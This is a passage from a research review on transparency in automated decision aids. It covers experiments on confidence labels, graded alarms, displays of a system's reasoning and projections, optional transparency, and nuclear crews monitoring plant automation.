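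Studies of busy operators have not found that fuller displays overload them. In the experiment with a second task, people made decisions faster with the fuller display, whereas overload should have slowed them down or made them miss the deadline. In the experiment with time limits, the fuller display still improved accuracy overall. Vogl and colleagues did not analyse busier and quieter moments separately, so their results do not show whether the panel became more of a burden as the aviators got busier.

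The effect of the second task looks more like deference than overload, and the two need different remedies. Designers can reduce overload by removing information. But if people are agreeing with a display without reading it closely, they may agree with a shorter one just as easily, and designers would do better to make errors stand out or reduce the operator's other tasks.

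## Whether showing the system's confidence improves reliance

Showing the system's confidence could help operators who accept wrong advice because they don't check it. They could follow the high-confidence advice and spend their time checking the rest. In most experiments, people agree with the system more when the displayed confidence is high and less when it is low, but their decisions improve much less consistently.

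### Reliability, uncertainty and confidence

An aid's overall reliability is a single figure for all its advice, so a participant who knows that the Recommender is right on 75% of missions can't tell from that figure which recommendations are wrong.

Uncertainty about the environment is uncertainty in the inputs to the aid's calculation. A display might warn that fog will slow a vehicle by an unknown amount, and Mercado's fullest display included this kind of information. The operator still has to work out whether the fog could change the recommendation, which it may not if one vehicle is a much better choice than the others.

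Confidence information covers one recommendation as a whole, taking into account fog and everything else. An aid that is right 75% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time on half its missions and 60% on the other half. A confidence label would let the operator see which half a mission belongs to, but not what to check.

### Pilots flying in icing conditions

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found a clear benefit from confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

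Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working. Participants in the vehicle task can't reverse a decision this way, because each mission ends with a single choice. Confidence information may be more useful when people can act, see the result and then reconsider.

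*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many of the pilots in the icing experiment said they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low. It also reports that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, so this strategy was sensible even though it meant rejecting some good advice.

### Confidence labels in the vehicle task

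Monica Tatasciore, Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft tested confidence labels and transparency together in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. Each of their 131 students completed 200 missions, 100 with the plain display and 100 with the fuller one. For 67 of the students, a label on every recommendation showed whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%.

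The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was right on 45 of the 50 "highly confident" missions and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones. So 20 of its 25 wrong recommendations were labeled "somewhat confident".

The researchers thought that the labels and the fuller display might work best together. The lower label would prompt people to study the bar graphs, and the bar graphs would help them find the error. This table gives the average results for each display and for the groups with and without labels:

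| | Plain display | Fuller display | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .86 | .91 | .88 | .89 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 | .73 | .72 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Response bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
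| Usability (0–100) | 58 | 61 | 59 | 59 |

The fuller display significantly changed every measure except the correct rejection rate. Based on these rates, people chose the right vehicle on about 83% of missions with the plain display and 87% with the fuller one. In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, they also averaged 83% and took about 14 seconds per mission. The Recommender, which was right only 75% of the time, therefore seems to have saved people time with the plain display without making them more accurate. However, they had less experience of the task when they practised.

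The labels had no significant overall effect on any measure, and they did not make the fuller display more useful. With the fuller display, hit rates rose by six percentage points without labels and by four with them. This difference was borderline and opposite to what the researchers had hoped for.

People had not ignored the labels, however:

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
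| Hit rate | .87 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .74 | .64 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the higher label, people agreed more, decided faster and reported less workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, did not differ significantly. The researchers think the labels made no difference overall because the two kinds of mission were equally common and their effects cancelled out. They suggest a rarer low-confidence label might work differently.

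The higher label seems to have changed people's behaviour more than the lower one. People rejected 73% of wrong advice when they saw no label, 74% when they saw "somewhat confident" and 64% when they saw "highly confident". Only five of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block had the higher label, so the drop hardly affected the overall rate, and the 64% is a rough estimate.

### When a confidence label can improve decisions

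A confidence label can help an operator who doesn't check the advice only if it changes whether accepting or rejecting it is more likely to be right. Suppose the operator has two options and no way to check. In the vehicle task, accepting all low-confidence advice gives 60% accuracy on those decisions and rejecting it all gives 40%, so the operator is better off accepting the advice whichever label it has. In the icing experiment, low-confidence advice is right only 25% of the time, so pilots could raise their accuracy on those decisions to 75% by doing the opposite of what the aid advised.

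The table compares these strategies with checking. The good checker accepts 87% of right advice and rejects 74% of wrong advice, as participants did on "somewhat confident" missions. The poor checker is hypothetical, and accepts 55% of right advice and rejects 55% of wrong advice.

| How often the advice is right | Accept all | Reject all | Check well | Check poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 77% | 55% |
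| 60% | 60% | 40% | 82% | 55% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 86% | 55% |

When advice is right 60% of the time, a good check raises accuracy by 22 points, while a poor one is worse than accepting everything. At 25%, a good check is barely better than rejecting everything. At 90%, even the good checker would do better to accept the advice unread, because checking would lead them to reject more correct advice than wrong advice. For this checker, checking stops helping once advice is right about 85% of the time. So between the two extremes, a confidence label is useful if it directs people to check advice that they can check well.

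The icing aid is also unusual. If an aid chooses between only two options and designers know its low-confidence advice is right only 25% of the time, they can program it to recommend the opposite. The advice would then be right 75% of the time, and pilots would no longer gain by rejecting it. The benefit McGuirl and Sarter found may therefore be larger than designers should expect from a better-adjusted aid.

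The calculation also treats both mistakes as equally bad. A person who can't check the advice should accept it only when the chance that it is right exceeds A/(A + B), where A is again the loss from accepting wrong advice and B is the loss from rejecting right advice. With equal losses, this threshold is 50%. If accepting wrong advice is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and such a person should reject "somewhat confident" advice. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%, and "highly confident" advice falls just short too. The same two labels could therefore be much more useful to some operators than to others.

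### How much the students could have gained

If both mistakes are equally bad, the formula given earlier puts the best response bias (c) at about −0.22 on "somewhat confident" missions. The students averaged −0.23, so they were about as willing to agree as they should have been. On "highly confident" missions, the best c was about −1.22, but they averaged −0.53, so they were too sceptical. They made the right choice on about 88% of these missions and would have been right on 90% if they had accepted every recommendation.

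Even perfect use of the labels would have improved accuracy only slightly. A person with a d′ of 2 on every mission and the best possible response bias would be right about 87% of the time without labels and 89% with them. The experiment was probably too small to detect such a difference reliably. It is therefore evidence that people didn't gain much from these labels, but weaker evidence that confidence information never helps.

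The possible time saving was greater. A participant who accepted every "highly confident" recommendation without reading it could have saved nearly ten seconds on half the missions. But the students had no other task, so they had little reason to save time.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

Some of the best evidence for showing confidence comes from alarm systems. Designers often set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble so that they miss nothing, but this produces many false alarms, which people learn to ignore. A likelihood alarm shows its confidence by grading its alerts, such as a red alarm for a probable fault and a yellow warning for a possible one.

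Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three systems in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system tested containers of the finished product. After each alert they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they couldn't inspect it first. Every system produced 68 alerts per 100 containers:

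| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

People made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with ungraded alarms, and fewer still with three. The grades helped, as low confidence helped the pilots, by changing which choice was more likely to be right. When ungraded alarms are true 43% of the time, a person who doesn't check does best by ignoring all 68, which leads to about 29 wrong decisions. With two grades, a person can repair the container after every red alarm and ignore every yellow warning, which leads to about 17.

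The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. People did not miss significantly fewer faults, and missed faults are the more dangerous mistake. About half the real faults in the two-grade system came with a yellow warning, so anyone who ignored yellow warnings would miss those faults. Ignoring yellow warnings was reasonable in the experiment, where people lost two points for either mistake, but it might be a bad policy in a plant where a missed fault could injure someone.

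With the three-grade system, people acted on most amber alerts but almost no yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated yellow as another form of "all clear". If so, an ungraded alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

The graded alarms did not improve performance on the ordering task in this experiment, but they did in an earlier one that Wiczorek and colleagues describe. Some people in the earlier experiment could inspect a container before deciding. They did so after 92% of ungraded alarms. When the alarms had two grades, they inspected the container after 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. They made about as many correct decisions about the containers with either system and completed more orders with the graded one.

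These people used confidence information as its designers would hope, checking only the doubtful cases. It helped that the check was easy and conclusive. Checking the Recommender is harder, and people who do it still make mistakes.

### Aids that give a graded rating

Graded ratings did not help in a simpler task where people could judge the evidence for themselves. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether an image of blue and orange dots had more blue or more orange. The split was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In two of the three experiments, each with about 40 people, it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14".

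The confidence ratings showed no sign of helping. The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. With or without ratings, people were right about 90% of the time, which was less often than the aid, so they would have done better to copy its answer every time.

Signal detection theory also gives a standard for the best possible use of the ratings. If the person and the aid make independent errors, and the person gives each source of evidence the right weight, their combined sensitivity is:

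d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ²)

Here d′ₚ is the person's sensitivity when working alone, which was about 2, and d′ₐ is the aid's, which was 3. Together they could have reached about 3.6, or 96% accuracy, but people reached only about 2.6. Someone making the best use of the aid's plain answers, without its confidence ratings, could have reached about 3.3. People therefore lost much more by overruling a good aid (about 0.7) than they could have gained from its ratings (about 0.3).

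One possible reason is that the ratings were hard to interpret. The experimenters told participants only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. Given how the ratings were generated, and assuming the two colours were equally common, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. Participants could learn this only from experience.

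In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested whether the format of an aid's confidence information affects how well people use it. They presented the aid's certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal phrase or a phrase combined with a visual scale. Performance was similar with all five formats and fell well short of the best possible. Changing the format alone therefore seems unlikely to close this gap, at least in this task.

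In another study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that an aid helped people distinguish signals when it was right 85% or 96% of the time, but not when it was right 60% of the time. "Somewhat confident" advice in the vehicle task was also right 60% of the time, which suggests that people gain little from such advice itself and have to rely on their own checking.

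### Confidence that misleads

People can follow a confidence rating too far, and other cues can make this worse. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then rated its confidence that the image contained an enemy target at 25%, 50% or 75%. These ratings were accurate. Students reported a target in 41% of the poor images that had none when the aid's confidence was 25%, and in 81% when it was 75%.

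This increase may have been reasonable. Targets were more common when the aid's confidence was higher, so it made sense to report them more readily, even though doing so raises more false alarms. But Spain and Bliss had also told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. With poor images and a rating of 50%, students told it was advanced raised false alarms on 68% of empty images, compared with 58% for those told it was obsolete. That rating gave them no reason to favour either answer, and the aid was equally accurate for both groups, so the description alone seems to have made the difference.

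Showing confidence causes a worse problem when the confidence is wrong. A system can report high confidence in bad advice because its data are missing a crucial fact, such as a hazard that its sensors didn't detect. The operator gets no warning of the gap, and the high confidence may discourage the check that would have exposed the error. The vehicle task illustrates the danger, since correct rejections fell from 74% to 64% even though the confidence labels were accurate on average.

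Two experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) examined systems whose stated confidence did not match their accuracy. People found the mismatch hard to detect, and it made them rely on the system less appropriately and benefit less from its help. Telling them how well calibrated the system's confidence was helped them notice the problem. Designers should therefore test a system's stated confidence against its actual accuracy, in the conditions where people will use it, before displaying it.

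### Telling people to check

Designers could instead monitor the person and step in when trust looks too high or too low. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in the vehicle task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make their decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display. The fuller display again improved accuracy, decision time and workload on its own.

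One possibility is that people ignored the messages; another is that they checked more carefully and still missed the errors. A reminder to check doesn't make a missing symbol on a bar graph easier to notice. If that was the problem, marking the difference between the map and the Recommender's calculation would help more than repeating the reminder.

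## Which information helps, and in what form

People can catch a system's mistake only if they have some evidence of it, and they are more likely to catch it if that evidence is easy to read. Designers can show the three kinds of content in the SAT model (goals, reasoning and projected outcomes), as well as uncertainty about the environment. Research support is strongest for showing reasoning, and there is some for showing uncertainty. The separate value of showing goals or projections is much less clear, because experimenters rarely test either alone.

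### Goals and proposed actions

Researchers know little about the effect of showing a system's goals, because nearly every display they compare includes them. Even the plainest display in Mercado's experiment stated the proposed plan, and participants in the vehicle task already knew what the Recommender was trying to do. Such experiments can only measure the effect of adding to this information.

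Gegoff and colleagues came closest to testing whether knowing a system's intentions improves people's judgement. Their participants received a recommendation on only half of their missions. A recommendation is a proposed action, so it belongs to Level 1 of the SAT model. Participants chose the better vehicle on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without one. But participants could copy the recommendation, so this difference doesn't show that knowing a system's intentions improves judgement.

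Information about a system's goals probably matters more when the system acts by itself. Someone choosing between two plans can see what the system proposes, but the 737 MAX pilots had no display of what MCAS was doing.

### Reasoning

In Mercado's experiment, college students managed a group of uninhabited vehicles on simulated military missions. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. An agent then proposed a preferred Plan A and an alternative Plan B, and the students had to weigh both against the commander's intent, the vehicles' capabilities and the conditions. According to Bhaskara, the second display added a text box giving the factors behind the agent's preference, such as speed, coverage and the environment, and a graphic showing these factors as wedges of different sizes and colours.

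When the screen showed the reasoning, students more often accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The average rates given earlier imply that their ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity, d′) roughly doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.6, while their overall tendency to agree with the advice (response bias, c) stayed near −0.3.

The vehicle experiments in Western Australia found no such improvement in rejecting wrong advice, possibly because of what the displays contained. The supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a student who read it carefully could find facts that counted against a bad plan. In the vehicle task, the bar graphs repeat the Recommender's mistake. If the Recommender fails to account for a storm, its graph makes the delayed vehicle look faster than it is, and a participant who trusts the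 graph has one more reason to accept the wrong plan.

The two tasks differ in other ways, so this is only a likely explanation. But it also fits the first convoy experiment, in which the commander's messages could contradict the agent's reason for a detour.

### Projected outcomes

The clearest sign that projections help comes from a later experiment with the robotic squad member, reported in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. Each participant used four displays in turn while watching for threats and keeping track of the robot. The simplest display showed the robot's goal, location and resources. The next added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. Another added its predicted resource use and arrival time, and the fullest also showed its uncertainty.

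Projections helped people predict what would happen to the robot. They also helped people understand why the robot was acting as it did, even though the display of its motive had not changed. This may be because a motive such as saving resources makes more sense to someone who can see that resources are about to run low. Participants also trusted the robot more when they saw projections, and their workload didn't differ significantly between displays.

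Two experiments described earlier gave less support for showing projections. None of Boyce's students named the projections as useful, and people in the route-planning task used more fuel when they saw projections than when they saw only the system's reasoning. Projections may help people understand a system without helping them make better decisions.

Kimberly Stowers and colleagues followed up Mercado's experiment with a similar task and a revised interface. Accounts differ on which displays they compared. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* and Bhaskara, the plainest display included reasoning, the next added projections, and the fullest added uncertainty. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* instead lists basic information, then reasoning, then uncertainty.

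On the first account, the displays built on one another like this:

| Addition | Example of what participants read |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | One aircraft is the fastest, and a ground vehicle can avoid pedestrians |
| Projections | The aircraft should arrive soonest, and the ground vehicle should move quickly on the base road |
| Uncertainty | The length of the search is uncertain, and the agent assumes it will be short |

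Participants made better decisions with projections than with reasoning alone, whether or not the display also showed uncertainty. But if the second account is right, this improvement is evidence for showing reasoning.

### Why stacked displays can mislead

Because experimenters usually stack the levels, even a clear improvement at the third step would not reveal what projections do by themselves. In this invented example, two systems produce identical results in a stacked experiment:

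| Display | Good decisions, system 1 | Good decisions, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 70% | 70% |
| Plan and reasoning | 78% | 78% |
| Plan, reasoning and projections | 82% | 82% |
| Plan and projections | 71% | 82% |

A stacked experiment measures only the first three rows, but the designer's choice depends on the last one. For system 1, projections are almost useless without the reasoning, so the designer should show both. For system 2, the projections provide all the benefit, so the designer could remove the reasoning and give operators less to read.

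This matters most for people in a hurry. Chen and colleagues thought they might manage without the reasoning, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested that idea. A suitable experiment would use all four displays in the table.

Inconsistent labels for transparency levels add to the problem. Gegoff and colleagues class their fullest display as Level 3 because it shows the projected effect of hazards on each vehicle. But those projections are sums that participants can check against the map, and another researcher might fairly class them as reasoning. Mercado's "Level 3" display mainly added statements about uncertainty.

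### Uncertainty about the environment

In Mercado's experiment, the fullest display showed students what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed, and made the corresponding wedges and vehicle icons transparent.

The addition helped students reject more wrong advice but barely changed how much right advice they accepted. Based on the rates, d′ rose again, to about 2.1, and c moved slightly away from agreement, to about −0.2. Response times did not differ significantly between the three displays.

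Students also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plainest. Their trust in its analysis of information didn't change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because that information was always accurate.

Other results on uncertainty information are less favourable. In the later robot experiment, adding uncertainty did not improve awareness further. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding it to the interface did not raise trust further. In Stowers's experiment, participants rated the display with uncertainty lowest for usability, though Bhaskara could not tell whether the difference was significant. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor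 accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but slowed them down and increased their workload.

The worst result came from the first convoy experiment, in which adding the age of the report undid most of the benefit of showing the reason. The overall workload ratings did not show a problem, but *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the separate parts of the ratings with physiological measures and found that this ambiguous information had increased effort.

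Wording may therefore matter as much as content. "Report received four hours ago" leaves the operator to work out what might have changed. If the display instead states that the agent assumes a short search, the operator may be able to check that assumption against what they know. For example, if the missing man was last seen near dense woodland, the operator can see that the assumption is probably wrong and reconsider the plan.

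### A score and how the system calculated it

Gegoff and colleagues tested three amounts of information in the vehicle task. They randomly assigned 142 students to three groups, and each student completed 120 missions of up to 60 seconds. One group saw only the map, the alerts and the weights. The medium group also saw the system's final scores as bars, much as on the partial display in the researchers' 2023 experiment. The high group saw the calculation as well, as on the full display. Both the medium and high groups also saw larger rows for the more important qualities.

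These are the averages across missions with and without a recommendation:

| | No added information | Final scores | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct decision | 14.2 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1–5) | – | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | – | 57.4 | 62.6 |

(The dashes are there because the group without added information had no system to rate on half of its missions.)

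Showing the calculation made the display easier to use, although it put more on the screen. People made correct decisions about four seconds faster than with the final scores alone, and they reported less workload. People can check the calculation by matching it with the map, but to check a final score they have to do the whole task manually and compare their answer with the bar.

The high group seems to have saved time without skipping the check. After every mission, the medium and high groups had three seconds to say whether the system's information had been accurate. Always answering "accurate" would have been right only about two-thirds of the time, but people averaged more than 90%, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The high group therefore seems to have checked about as well in less time, which helps to explain why showing the calculation often makes people faster without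 helping them reject more wrong advice.

Compared with people who saw no added information, the high group was 1.5 seconds slower and reported slightly more workload, though both differences are small enough to be chance. The medium group was nearly six seconds slower and reported eight points more workload. An experiment with only the medium and high groups would have found that more transparency made people four seconds faster and lowered workload by six points, but part of that apparent benefit arises because the medium display slowed people down and added to their workload.

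Some of that slowdown may have come from how the experiment was designed. The group without added information had nothing to judge after each mission, while the other two groups had to keep track of whether the system was accurate. This extra task would slow people down whatever the display looked like.

The same problem applies to the 2023 experiment, in which correct decisions were 4.5 seconds faster with the full display than with the partial one. The difference may be due more to the partial display than to any benefit of transparency over showing nothing.

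### The same information without a recommendation

Each student in this experiment completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Miller and others argue that a recommendation discourages people from thinking about the evidence, so Gegoff and colleagues predicted that the added information would improve choices more without a recommendation.

The results did not support the prediction. With recommendations, people who saw added information chose the better vehicle on 91% of missions, about four or five percentage points more often than people who didn't. Without recommendations, they were right on 86% of missions, and the information made no significant difference.

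Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved choices only when it came with recommendations. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. Their figures imply that the benefit without recommendations was at most about two points, and a direct test found no significant difference between the benefits with and without recommendations (p = .28). A small benefit that doesn't depend on recommendations could have produced the same results.

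There was some sign that people read more carefully without a recommendation. They judged the accuracy of the system's information correctly on 94% of missions, compared with 93% when they had a recommendation. The difference was significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct judgement over 60 missions. The workload results are also consistent with more careful reading. Without recommendations, people with added information reported more workload than people without it, but there was no significant difference when recommendations were provided. Any closer reading didn't lead to noticeably better choices.

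Recommendations helped overall. Correct decisions took 16.1 seconds with them and 17.4 seconds without, and people rated the system as more usable when it gave recommendations. People who had the Recommender's advice also did better than people choosing without it, and better than the Recommender alone, which was right on 82.5% of missions.

This experiment only partly tested Miller's proposal, because the bars came close to being a recommendation. On 40% of missions, a single quality had most of the weight, and the vehicle with the shorter bar for that quality was in effect the system's choice. Miller's evaluative AI would instead present evidence for and against whichever option the person wanted to consider. The experiment is better evidence about a simpler change, removing the recommended answer from the same display, which made decisions worse on this task.

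### Letting people choose how much to see

If people read information more carefully when they expect it to be useful, designers might do better to let them ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues call this adaptable transparency. They tested it in two vehicle experiments with a Recommender that was right on 80% of missions.

In the first experiment, 73 students had six seconds to look over each mission before the scores and the recommendation appeared. They rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. On 50 missions they then chose the plain or the fuller display, and on 100 others the experimenters chose for them. The second experiment, with 88 students, had no preview. Students completed 50 missions with the plain display, 50 with the fuller one, and 50 on which they started with the plain display and could click for more at any time.

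| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| Students who always chose it | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |

Choosing the fuller display caused no delay and little clutter, but students still did not choose it on most missions. They used it selectively. In the first experiment, they gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to missions on which they chose it and 3.9 to the others. Choosing it more often for harder missions is sensible, since people can check an easy mission from the map.

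The students chose it in 40% of high-risk missions, where a mistake would cost them more money, and in 37% of low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference. They should have chosen it more often in high-risk missions, because a check is worth more when more money is at stake. Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the students failed to notice the risk, because people in Loft's experiment had checked more under the same kind of incentive.

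When people could choose whether to see the fuller display, they accepted more right advice than with the plain display in both experiments, but neither their sensitivity (how well they told right advice from wrong) nor their correct rejection rate improved significantly. They did no better than when the fuller display was always there. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice, perhaps because they had to make a separate decision before each one. In the second experiment, where they could leave the plain display as it was, workload did not differ significantly.

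An earlier study, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), had more encouraging results. Some people could request parts of an agent's explanation as they needed them, while others had to step through the whole explanation in a fixed order. Those who could choose trusted the agent more and performed at least as well. Tatasciore and colleagues add that this group decided faster and asked for the fuller information on 68% of trials.

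The results probably differ because the studies compared choice with different things. Vered's other group had to go through every step, so people who were allowed to skip steps could save time. In the vehicle experiments, the fuller display appeared all at once and people could ignore any part of it. The studies suggest that letting people choose what to see is better than making them read everything, but not clearly better than leaving all the information on the screen.

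About a fifth of the students in the two vehicle experiments never requested the fuller display, so for them a system with optional transparency was the same as an opaque one. This is a problem for Vogl and colleagues' recommendation that cockpits be opaque by default, with transparency on request.

Some students may have passed over the fuller display because they had not yet learned to use it. In the second experiment, people who began with the fuller display did no better in their first 50 missions than people who began with the plain one. In the last 50 missions, people with the fuller display decided faster and had significantly higher sensitivity than those with the plain one. Each comparison involved only about 60 people, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, designers should let people practise with a display before asking whether they want it.

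### What makes advice checkable

A display can explain advice at length without giving the operator any way to test it. To verify something on the screen, a person needs to compare it with something else they can see or already know. The kinds of information in these experiments differ a good deal in this respect:

| What the display shows | What the person can compare it with | Mistake they might find |
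|---|---|---|
| A final score | Their own calculation | A wrong score, once they have redone the sum |
| The hazards counted and the amount for each | The map | A missing hazard or a wrong amount |
| A reason, such as fog on the route | More recent messages | A reason that no longer applies |
| The age of a report | Any later news | Possibly old information, though it may still be correct |
| An assumption, such as a short search | What they know of the situation | An unrealistic assumption |
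| A projected outcome, such as arriving first | The facts behind the projection | A projection that doesn't follow from those facts |

Operators can't easily check a projection by itself, because they must decide before they see the outcome. To check a prediction that an aircraft will arrive first, for example, an operator needs to know its speed, its distance and the weather it will meet. This is a reason to show at least some of the reasoning beside a projection, even for people in a hurry.

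The layout should make the comparison as short as possible. The fuller display in the vehicle task uses the same hazard symbols as the map, so people can match them without translating words into numbers. That may be why it took less effort to use, but Gegoff's experiment can't confirm this because the high group got more content as well as more symbols. Comparing Mercado's experiment with Stowers's doesn't isolate the effect of format either. Response times rose with transparency only in Stowers's experiment, but it changed both the interface and the steps between displays. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to present the same facts as text to one group and as symbols to another.

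A designer could make omissions easier to notice by listing every hazard on the route and marking each one "counted" or "not counted", so that an overlooked storm would still appear in the list. None of these experiments tested such a list. In the vehicle task, all the hazards are already on the map, so software could even compare them with the hazards it had counted and correct the score before anyone saw it.

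People are more useful as checkers when they know something the system doesn't. For example, a commander might tell the convoy operator that the fog has cleared. If the system doesn't receive that message, it can't detect that its advice to take a detour is out of date. The operator can catch the mistake only if the display shows that fog is the reason for the detour. For errors like this, a short list of the facts and assumptions behind the advice may be more useful than a full account of the calculation.

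## Whether the results hold for trained operators and for larger automated systems

Experiments with licensed nuclear crews and ship navigators suggest that transparent displays can help trained operators. But there are few such experiments, and in the one where automation ran a whole plant, crews noticed fewer problems when they used transparent displays.

Most of the evidence on accepting and rejecting advice comes from students who spend an hour or two on a task they have never done before. The automation they use is often wrong, and they often learn straight away whether they chose correctly. If a Recommender is right on 75% of missions and each mission lasts 25 seconds, it gives bad advice about every 100 seconds. Nuclear operators and ship's officers have years of training, handle several tasks at once, and use automation that may run for months without a serious fault. Only four of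 the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people with relevant expertise, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

Expertise could make transparency more or less useful. Experienced operators can often infer what automation is doing from the plant's readings, so they may gain little from a display that shows it. A new panel could also disrupt their routines for scanning their screens. But they may recognise an odd valve position that a student would overlook.

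### Showing nuclear crews what small devices are doing

Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed crews at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole nuclear plant.

Two of the experiments were about devices that each control a small part of the plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes the main kinds. Interlocks prevent certain actions in safety-critical situations, and controllers regulate quantities such as pressure and temperature. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections keep them within safety limits. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

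Automatic controllers can hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, for example, its controller might open the inlet valve further to keep the level steady. The operator would then see a normal level, and the only sign of the leak would be a valve that is more open than usual.

With the traditional interface, operators had to infer this activity. The transparent interface showed it beside each component, gave details of controllers and programs on dedicated displays, and added verbal messages. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews using the transparent interface responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing a start-up sequence. The crews also rated their tasks as less complex, and the study used these ratings to measure workload.

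These results support the awareness view in a way the vehicle experiments could not, because a crew can't get better at noticing deviations just by agreeing with the automation. However, a message that names failed equipment is also an alarm, so part of the benefit may have come from alerting the crews rather than helping them understand the automation.

The second of these experiments seems to provide most of the support. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and Saarni, 2002) appears to describe the same two experiments, in which operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. Only in the second experiment did the interface have a clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, and only then did operators' ratings of their own awareness (on SART) improve.

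The content of the messages may explain the difference. In the first experiment, the messages identified the failed equipment. In the second, some also gave the cause, and operators reported better awareness with those messages than with the others. This fits the earlier evidence that showing reasons helps, although people may also feel better informed when given a reason, whether or not they understand the plant any better. Skjerve and colleagues had concluded from the first experiment that the interface needed specific changes, so other design improvements may also have contributed.

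### When the automation ran the whole plant

In the remaining experiment, run in 2009, an agent called Plant Automation carried out the start-up procedure, taking the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. If a problem arose, such as one with the seal steam, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state until the operators resolved the problem and pressed "Continue".

Greg Jamieson presented the displays and some results in slides that Johnsen (2011) collected in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*. One display used circles to show the agent's status and planned activities, with details of the current step and any alarms. Another had a sector for each part of the start-up procedure. These displays were separate from the ordinary plant displays, which crews had in both conditions. Without the agent's displays, crews had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's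 readings.

The results were quite different from those for component displays:

| | Component displays | Whole-plant agent displays |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations noticed | More | Fewer |
| Goals achieved | More | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in the second experiment only | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |

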